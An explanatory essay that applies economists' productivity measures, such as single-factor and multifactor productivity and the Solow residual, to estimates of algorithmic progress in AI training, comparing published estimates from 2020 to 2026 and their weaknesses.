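# Single-factor and multifactor productivity measures of algorithmic progress in AI

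## Productivity measures and the two stages of AI development

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to build AI systems, as opposed to growth in the computing power and data they use. Developers train a modern AI model by running a large body of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, and researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by that reduction. If a result that once took 100 units of training compute now takes 25, they report a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

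To an economist, the fourfold gain is the narrowest kind of productivity figure, with one output and one input. It leaves out the people AI companies pay to look for better methods and the large amount of computing power used for trial runs. Economists have dealt with the same problem in measuring the productivity of farms, factories and whole countries since the 1930s, and most of their terms also apply to AI.

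### Output over input

*Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons* (O'Donnell, 2026) defines productivity as the quantity of output divided by the quantity of input. The common measures differ in which inputs they count. A single-factor measure uses one input; labour productivity, for example, is output per worker or per hour. Multifactor productivity uses an aggregate of some inputs but not all, and total factor productivity uses an aggregate of every input. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the last two terms as synonyms in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook. According to its *Technical Notes*, the bureau replaced "multifactor" with "total factor" in its 2020 data release without changing the method. "Multifactor" fits AI better, since nobody outside the companies has a full count of the inputs.

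Because this definition uses quantities, a company that doubles its prices and sells the same amount doubles its revenue per worker without becoming more productive. O'Donnell therefore excludes measures based on revenue or cost, which mix changes in quantities with changes in prices. AI has no obvious physical unit of output, and benchmark scores, the usual substitute, need a lot of work before anyone can treat them as quantities.

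Single-factor productivity measures are affected by changes in the other inputs. For example, a farmer who buys a tractor harvests more per hour of labour without working any better. The OECD's *Identifying the Main Drivers of Productivity Growth* gives this well-known weakness as the reason many economists prefer multifactor measures.

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, gives an early example of how much productivity measures can differ. Between 1869–78 and 1944–53, US net national product grew about thirteenfold, hours worked about threefold and the capital stock almost tenfold. Output per hour therefore rose by a factor of 4.3, but output per unit of capital rose by a factor of only 1.3. Abramovitz then combined the two inputs, giving labour three times the weight of capital because labour earned roughly three times as much of the national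 income, and found that output per unit of combined input rose by a factor of 3.5. A geometric average of the same two series, with the same weights, gives about 3.2 instead.

Suppose a research laboratory triples its output over some period while tripling its compute and employing 1.5 times as many researchers. With equal weights on compute and researchers, the combined input grows by a factor equal to their geometric average, the square root of 3 × 1.5, or about 2.12.

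| Measure | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher | 3 ÷ 1.5 | doubles |
| Output per unit of compute | 3 ÷ 3 | none |
| Multifactor productivity | 3 ÷ 2.12 | rises 1.41 times |

All of these figures are correct, but they suggest different conclusions about the laboratory. Output per researcher doubled partly because each researcher now has twice as much compute, so the doubling alone doesn't show that the staff is much better. With compute weighted at one half, doubling the compute per researcher would by itself raise output per researcher by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2), and the multifactor gain accounts for the other factor of 1.41. Output per unit of compute stayed flat despite the same multifactor gain, because each unit of compute now has only half as many people directing it.

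The multifactor gain depends heavily on the weights. It falls to 1.07 times when compute has nine tenths of the weight and rises to 1.87 times when researchers do. Economists usually set each input's weight to its share of total cost, based on production theory.

### The production function and the residual

A production function is a rule that relates the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. In the textbook version an economy makes output Q from capital K (machines, buildings) and labour L:

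Q = A × F(K, L)

The term A represents how much the economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour. A firm that buys more machines moves along the production function, whereas a rise in A shifts the whole function, so the same machines and workers produce more.

An input's elasticity is the percentage change in output from a one per cent change in that input while the other inputs stay fixed. If output is proportional to the square root of compute, the elasticity is 0.5, so one per cent more compute raises output by about half a per cent. The equal weights in the laboratory example amount to assuming an elasticity of 0.5 for both compute and researchers.

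Nobody can observe A directly. The American economist Robert Solow showed in 1957 how to back it out from things that statisticians do observe, and Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, retraces the steps. Write the production function in growth rates, and the growth of output becomes the growth of A plus the growth of each input multiplied by its elasticity. The elasticities are also invisible. But if firms pay each input the value of what its last unit adds to output, then the share of income that goes to an input equals its elasticity, and national accounts do record income shares. Put the shares in and rearrange:

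growth of A = growth of Q − (capital share × growth of K) − (labour share × growth of L)

The right-hand side is the Solow residual, the part of output growth left over after subtracting the weighted growth of the inputs. For example, in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for American private business, reproduced by Hulten, output grew 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1996, while capital services grew 3.7 per cent and labour input 1.4 per cent. With a capital share of about 35 per cent, the inputs account for 2.2 percentage points of the annual output growth, and the remaining 1.2 points are the residual.

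For national economies, statisticians often use percentage changes in the formula, which causes little error when quantities grow by three per cent a year. Quantities in AI often multiply severalfold within a year or two, so the analyst has to subtract logarithms instead. For the laboratory above, this gives 1.10 − 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, which is the logarithm of 1.41, the factor by which productivity grew. Percentages would give 200 − 100 − 25 = 75, overstating that factor as 1.75.

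The residual equals productivity growth only under certain conditions. If firms have enough market power to charge more than their marginal cost, income shares no longer match elasticities and the estimate is wrong. Economists disagree about whether constant returns to scale, where doubling every input exactly doubles output, is another condition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists it among the assumptions, but Hulten points out that no step from the production function to the residual needs it. I think both can be right, depending on what the residual is meant to measure. Without constant returns, the residual can still track A, but it no longer tracks productivity as O'Donnell defines it, which is output divided by input. A firm that doubles every input and triples its output has become more productive by that definition, even though A has not changed.

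Abramovitz had already called the residual a "measure of our ignorance". In the full sentence, which the economist Albert Link quotes, he also took it as a sign of where economists should look next. The phrase has lasted because a residual includes everything that the analyst failed to count or counted badly. It reflects better technology and better organisation but also, as Hulten warns, measurement errors, omitted inputs and mistakes in the model. These errors can be large. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two estimates of annual growth in Chinese total factor productivity after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent and the other close to zero. They differ largely because of a disagreement over how much China was producing in 1978.

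Residuals in AI can likewise include gains that don't come from better algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on how much time language models save people in consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It divides a total effect of 0.083 into 0.048 associated with larger training compute and a remainder of 0.035, which it labels algorithmic progress and compares to the Solow residual. (The paper puts the split at 56 and 44 per cent; the rounded coefficients give 58 and 42.) The remainder includes "user learning", which is a real gain but comes from people getting better at using a chatbot, not from improved algorithms.

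### Training and research

The term "AI progress" covers two different production processes, and much confusion about productivity comes from treating them as one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models them separately.

In training, a developer combines compute, data and algorithms to produce a model with certain capabilities. Productivity at this stage is how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. This is a single-factor productivity measure because compute is the only input in the denominator.

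In the research stage, the product is better algorithms, and researchers use compute in two ways to look for them. Experimental compute goes into research runs that do not produce the released model, such as small-scale tests of new ideas, comparisons between designs, and failed attempts. Research inference compute goes into running existing AI systems that help with the research, for instance by writing code. Productivity in this stage is how much algorithmic improvement comes from a given number of researchers and a given amount of each kind of compute.

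The word "compute" thus refers to different things in the two stages. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, while 90 per cent went to experiments. The usual measure of algorithmic progress includes only final training compute, so by that estimate it leaves out most of the compute OpenAI used for development.

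The output of the research stage, better algorithms, is measured as a residual in the training stage. Researchers can't directly observe the quality of a company's algorithms, so they infer it, as Cunningham and colleagues say, from the growth in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, rises with the square root of training compute when methods stay the same. A developer uses four times as much compute as before, which should double capability, but capability triples. Tripling capability with the old methods would have taken nine times the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. This factor is the output of the research stage, assuming that data and everything else left out of the calculation stayed constant.

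Unlike Solow's A, which multiplies the whole production function, algorithmic efficiency multiplies only training compute, and the product of the two is called effective compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which treats compute as the capital of AI research, therefore classes algorithmic efficiency as capital-augmenting technical progress, meaning that better algorithms act like extra machines. In the example, capability was 1.5 times higher than compute alone would explain, which at an elasticity of 0.5 is equivalent to a 2.25-fold saving in compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the same conversion with real data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and find a gain of roughly 3.5 times a year.

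Hulten notes that Solow's A, the residual in national productivity accounts, is supposed to capture only costless improvements, "the proverbial manna from heaven", because national statistics already count scientists and their laboratories in labour and capital. Measures of the training stage in AI leave these inputs out, so the residual includes improvements that companies paid for through salaries and experimental compute. A fast-rising residual is therefore compatible with research becoming either cheaper or far more expensive. Distinguishing between them requires analysing the second stage, in which research produces the improvements.

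Mixing the stages produces errors in either direction. If a company trains its next model with the same methods and ten times the compute, capability per researcher rises even though the researchers discovered nothing. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year when the company also triples its research staff and experimental compute, a measure based only on training compute reflects the gain but not the extra research effort.

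There is also a difference between a stock and a flow. Training draws on all the algorithms that anyone has found so far, whereas a year of research adds to them, so dividing the level of algorithmic efficiency by this year's headcount would credit current staff with the work of their predecessors. The standard production function for research, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, has the rate of improvement on the left-hand side for this reason. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues it is

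growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where I is the research input and θ a constant. A positive β means that further improvements get harder as the stock of ideas grows. If λ is below one, doubling the research input at a given moment less than doubles the pace, for example because teams duplicate each other's work.

Each stage also contributes to the other, because a more capable model can do more of the research that improves the algorithms used to train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues base their account of self-improving AI on this loop. Part of the research input to be measured is therefore itself a product of AI development, and its quality keeps changing.

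The result then depends on what goes into I, so the analyst must again choose between one input and several. Erdil and colleagues give the example of software, where an analyst who counts only researchers may miss that growth in computing power for experiments also contributed to progress. The fitted equation would then attribute to researchers progress that came from computing power, much as output per researcher did in the invented laboratory.

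## Progress per unit of training compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures every kind of improvement, from a new network design to cleaner training text, by how many times it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Computer scientists have long judged ordinary algorithms in a similar way, comparing sorting methods by the number of operations each takes to sort a list. Training a neural network has no such definite endpoint, so Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the performance of an earlier model as the target and counted the operations later methods needed to match it.

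An improvement in training efficiency can be measured as compute saved or as performance gained. Suppose that a model's test score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and that last year's methods give a score of 50 with 10^24 FLOP. If this year's methods are four times as efficient, a developer can reach 50 with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Or the developer can still use 10^24 FLOP and reach 56, which would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods.

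The new training run has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24, which is its actual compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency relative to last year's methods. If the developer also triples actual compute, effective compute is twelve times last year's, and the score rises to about 61.

Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by imagining researchers scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. The researchers could use more compute, more data, larger networks and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years, and Hernandez and Brown estimated a 25-fold gain in efficiency from their own measurements. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this the more speculative part of their work, because the 25-fold gain came from one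 modest image-recognition task and the 300,000-fold growth came from the largest experiments in the field.

The two readings agree only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. They also differ when developers use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, explains in a February 2026 overview that a developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to match the resulting model with much less compute. But using another 10^25 FLOP on distillation won't take the developer beyond that model, because there is no better model to copy. Distillation therefore lets the developer reach the same capability with less compute, but not greater capability with the same compute.

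### Holding performance fixed

The most direct way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed performance level. Hernandez and Brown used the performance of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. When they tested their copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 79.1 per cent of images.

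They then trained a series of later designs, mostly from existing open-source code, and noted when each one reached that accuracy. They calculated the compute for each design by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute in total. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, which is an increase of about 1.7 times a year. Hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

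Small training choices affected the result considerably. Hernandez and Brown changed the later models' schedule for lowering the learning rate, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold saving would have been 30-fold.

The rate also varied between tasks:

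| Task | Saving in compute | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet level | 44 times | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition, level of the later ResNet-50 | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (video game) | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

The last two rows mostly reflect single research groups improving their own recent systems, which is easier than improving on the work of a whole field. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing these two rows with the others.

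Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed performance level also leaves out progress made before any system first reached that level. AlexNet performed at a level no earlier system had reached, and matching it with 2011 methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but nobody ran that experiment. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up an early game-playing method to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top Go professional, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They concluded that their approach probably understates algorithmic progress.

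Counting operations, unlike counting money or time, keeps hardware out of the measure. In a public contest for cheap training, entrants cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50 accuracy 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Operations fell only tenfold over four years. Cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of those chips all contributed to the cost saving.

The same distinction applies to a figure from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. They attribute the whole fall to algorithmic progress, but the footnote with the figure gives neither a source nor the hardware. Training time is the number of operations divided by the speed of the machine, so the figure measures algorithmic efficiency only if both machines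 were equally fast. If the 2026 machine were ten times as fast, algorithms would account for a 70-fold reduction, or about 1.8 per year. If it were slower, for instance because it had fewer chips, algorithms would account for more than a 700-fold reduction. The figure shouldn't count as an estimate of algorithmic efficiency until someone establishes whether it includes faster hardware.

### Fitting a statistical model

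Retraining old and new designs is expensive, and developers of large language models rarely publish enough detail for anyone to do it. The alternative is to collect published results and fit an equation that relates performance to compute, data and time. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet in 2022. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This is much faster than the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet. The gap is in the direction one would expect if the fixed-level method understates progress.

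Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text, and started from a known scaling law for loss:

loss = L₀ + u ÷ N^α + v ÷ D^δ

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and u, v, α and δ are constants. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

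This law has no place for better methods. To make one, the researchers replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

effective N = N × e^(m(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

Substituting these gives the equation that they fitted:

loss = L₀ + (u ÷ N^α) × e^(−αm(Y − Y₀)) + (v ÷ D^δ) × e^(−δn(Y − Y₀))

If a model from 2022 predicts text better than a model from 2018 with the same N and D, the equation can account for the difference only through m and n, the annual growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency.

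The last step converts the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, m and n, into a growth rate for effective compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate m + n when the actual number of parameters and amount of data stay the same. Its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ (m + n). For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

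Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard text datasets, and about 231 of the models had all the necessary information. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Most versions omitted L₀ because the data were too noisy to estimate it and it made little difference to the doubling time. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which later writers usually round to 3 times a year. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

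The preferred estimate's interval has since widened too. The economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, though Anson Ho says the bug made little difference to the results. A recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate at about 3 times a year but gave an interval of 1.5 to 64 times.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold, with physical compute contributing a little under two thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure because no later model in their data matched an earlier one with even 10,000 times less compute. Hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model large enough for such a saving to be possible, so the long-run figure is an extrapolation rather than an observed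 gain.

They also used a modified equation to estimate the effect of a single invention, the transformer, which is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Switching to it from the designs it replaced was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute (with an uncertainty interval of 3 to 46 times), or to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

The whole approach is weakened because developers have tended to adopt better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the data contain little information about how much each contributed. The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date.

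### Estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two causes by looking at models that differ only in size. They gave each model a single capability score, estimated from its results on many tests, and used a simpler equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta used the same methods and data for every model size within a family, so compute should explain the differences in capability. The average slope was 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers calculated b for every other model from its capability and compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

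A year's increase in b can be expressed as the factor by which compute would have had to grow to raise capability by the same amount. That factor is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Measured as capability instead, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. The leading models were gaining 0.55 units a year in total, so by this estimate algorithms contributed a little over half of the gain.

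Because the slope k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimate. The second LLaMA family had a slope of 0.20, which gave an estimate of 4× per year. LLaMA 3.1 had a slope of 0.12, which gave 20× per year. A lower slope means that capability rises less with compute, so more of the observed improvement is attributed to algorithms. Across the three families, and allowing for statistical error, the estimates ranged from 1× to 50× per year. The researchers were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

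They also tried other ways of using much the same data:

- Estimating k from all models together, instead of within families, gave 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low. Later models had both more compute and better methods, so the fitted slope credits compute with some of what the methods did.
- Fitting compute and release date at the same time gave 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40.
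- Grouping models into narrow bands of capability, and following the least compute in each band, gave results from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

The third method applies the fixed-performance approach of 2020 to whatever models companies happened to release, so release dates and compute budgets strongly affect the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to a gain of about 240 million times in a year (5^12).

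*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates algorithmic progress at roughly 3.5 times a year, also using a slope taken from families of models, in this case Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. Within the families, the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute was about 0.45. The time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3 times a year. With unchanged methods, that growth would have required nearly 14 times as much training compute each year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3.4, close to the published result. If it grew fivefold, they account for only 2.7. The published 95 per cent interval, converted from logarithms, runs from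 about 2 to 37 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives the highest of the recent estimates. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each of a series of score thresholds, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. At the median threshold, the training compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average of the thresholds, weighted by his own judgement, gave a factor of about 60.

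Scher's average differs from his median because of a few very steep trend lines, so the median is safer. At a threshold of 45 points, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, which Anson Ho calls a ludicrously fast estimate. After taking other research into account, Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

All these figures mainly describe pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then adjust the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems, and they publish little about how much compute this takes. Anson Ho's overview lists three rough figures for the gains from post-training. Individual techniques have usually improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. The first reasoning models, which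 work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10 times on tests of science and mathematics. The AI company Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training at 3 times per year, without giving its reasoning.

Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next. He believes the rate is at least several-fold a year mainly because different methods and individual comparisons both support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. This comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

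| Estimate | Stage of training | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, whole training run | Fixed performance | 1.7 times | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers, whole training run | Statistical model | 2.5 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | Statistical model | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated data) |
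| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model, slope from model families | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model, slope from model families | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| The same, compute and date fitted together | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
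| The same, capability bands | Mostly pre-training | Fixed performance | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 (across bands) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fixed performance | 16 times (median), 60 times (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (80%, around a forecast of 20) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The central figures from 2025 and 2026 in the table are all higher than those from earlier years, but this is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The later studies use broader measures of capability and include some of the gains from post-training. The intervals also overlap almost entirely and are of different kinds. A 95 per cent confidence interval covers statistical error within one method, whereas the range across LLaMA families shows how much the estimate varies when a single input to the method changes.

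### Catch-up and the frontier

Part of the disagreement arises because "algorithmic progress" can refer to two different quantities. Scher set out to measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that nobody has reached before. Catch-up matters most for how soon a dangerous capability spreads to people with small budgets, while frontier progress matters for how far the leading companies could advance if their compute stopped growing.

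Only catch-up can be observed directly. Measuring frontier progress requires an estimate of how well older methods would have performed with today's compute, usually made by extending a scaling law beyond the sizes that anyone trained. Either rate can be the faster one. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on the leading model's outputs and know that the goal is attainable. Frontier progress can be faster if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, since a modest improvement in methods could then be worth an enormous amount of compute.

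A reader of Scher's post objected that his result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are reputed to have made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the next competent developer to reach it seems to have made a huge leap in efficiency, although better methods may already have existed elsewhere. Scher acknowledged one clear case. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to pass 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to be the result of one week's discoveries.

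In reply, Scher removed both models and ran the analysis again. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. At the threshold of 45 points, the rate was still about 3,000 times a year without Grok 3. He also pointed to the thresholds of 30, 35 and 40 points, where neither model affects the result and the rates were between 16 and 26. The critic accepted that the original claim had been wrong, though he still thought it significant that one or two models could move the average so much.

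I think Scher's reply is convincing about catch-up. The evidence for a rate above 3 times a year doesn't depend on those two models, and the critic agreed that 3 was too low. Both forecast how far the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher's central figure was 20-fold, and the critic's was about 13-fold.

The reply does not settle how fast methods improve at the frontier, a question Ho and colleagues come closer to answering in their 2025 paper. Besides the models with the highest capability at each date, they tracked those with the highest b, meaning the best methods for their amount of compute. The estimate rose from 6 times a year to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. But this calculation, like Scher's, can include only models whose compute outsiders have estimated. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often keep the figure secret,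 so data are scarcest for the developers whose methods are probably the best.

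## What the compute-only measure wrongly credits to algorithms

All the estimates so far assume that any growth in capability not explained by training compute is algorithmic progress. Anson Ho tests this assumption in Epoch AI's overview by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. His best guess is that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. DeepSeek-V3 has newer versions of several components and uses only part of its network on each piece of text, but these changes hardly seem enough to explain a factor of a million. Some of the measured gain must come from elsewhere, and the candidates are the growth of compute itself, better data, uncounted compute, and differences between laboratories.

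### Improvements that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimated trend. They began with ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation, researchers replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs.

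Most of the individual savings were small. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and moving it from after each layer to before it reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components gave an expected gain of 3.43 times, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 times (or 2.7, if they compared individual training runs instead of fitted lines). They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved. The innovations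 they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and others from the literature for less than another 10, which leaves most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading design for text before 2017) of different sizes to see whether the savings change with scale. A Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much. The part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap keeps widening as compute grows. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one, which suggests that the smaller innovations save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

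Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2025, and calculated a total gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer contributed a factor of 846, and changing how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text contributed a factor of almost 10. Together, these two changes make up 91 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else the researchers included contributed a factor of about 2.5.

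The change in how developers divide compute between model size and data shows how one discovery can look like years of progress. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that developers put most additional compute into model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues, switching to the Chinchilla rule barely reduces the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP, but reduces it by a factor of 1.8 at 10^21 and a factor of 9 at 2 × 10^23. A developer who adopted the rule in 2022 and discovered nothing afterwards would therefore show a bigger gain over the old rule with each larger model.

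The study's weak point is that its conclusion extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Ho notes that the training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the results for 10^23 depend on extending the scaling lines by about five orders of magnitude. Even the 26-fold figure seems to need some extrapolation, since an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the Transformer at that point. Over such distances, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. The paper's sensitivity analysis has a central estimate of 3,360 times for 2023, whereas the main text gives 6,930. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives estimates from 485 to 35,860, even if both lines keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM, and there is little research on LSTM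 scaling to draw on.

So the 21,400 figure is a rough illustration. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much better supported, because this growth appears within or close to the range of the experiments. An earlier study of speech models that Gundlach and colleagues cite also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs.

### Neutral and biased technical change

Economists call technical change neutral if it raises output by the same proportion whatever inputs a producer uses, and biased if it favours some inputs or production methods over others. Tractors, for example, are biased towards large fields, so if farms merge and buy more land, tractors make them more productive per hectare even though the tractors themselves have not improved.

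The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency assumes neutrality. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues writes it in its simplest form as C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute, so an analyst can calculate A as C ÷ T. For contrast, the appendix gives an extreme case of bias towards large scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. Better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to exploit them. Suppose that A is 100 and the developer's compute grows:

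| Training compute T | True quality of algorithms A | Capability C | Measured efficiency C ÷ T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 50 |

When compute rises from 10 to 50, measured efficiency rises fivefold even though the algorithms haven't changed. The gains stop at 100, where compute catches up with the algorithms. The last row shows the opposite error. A tenfold improvement in algorithms at a compute of 50 leaves capability unchanged, so the measure doesn't record the improvement until years later, when compute has increased.

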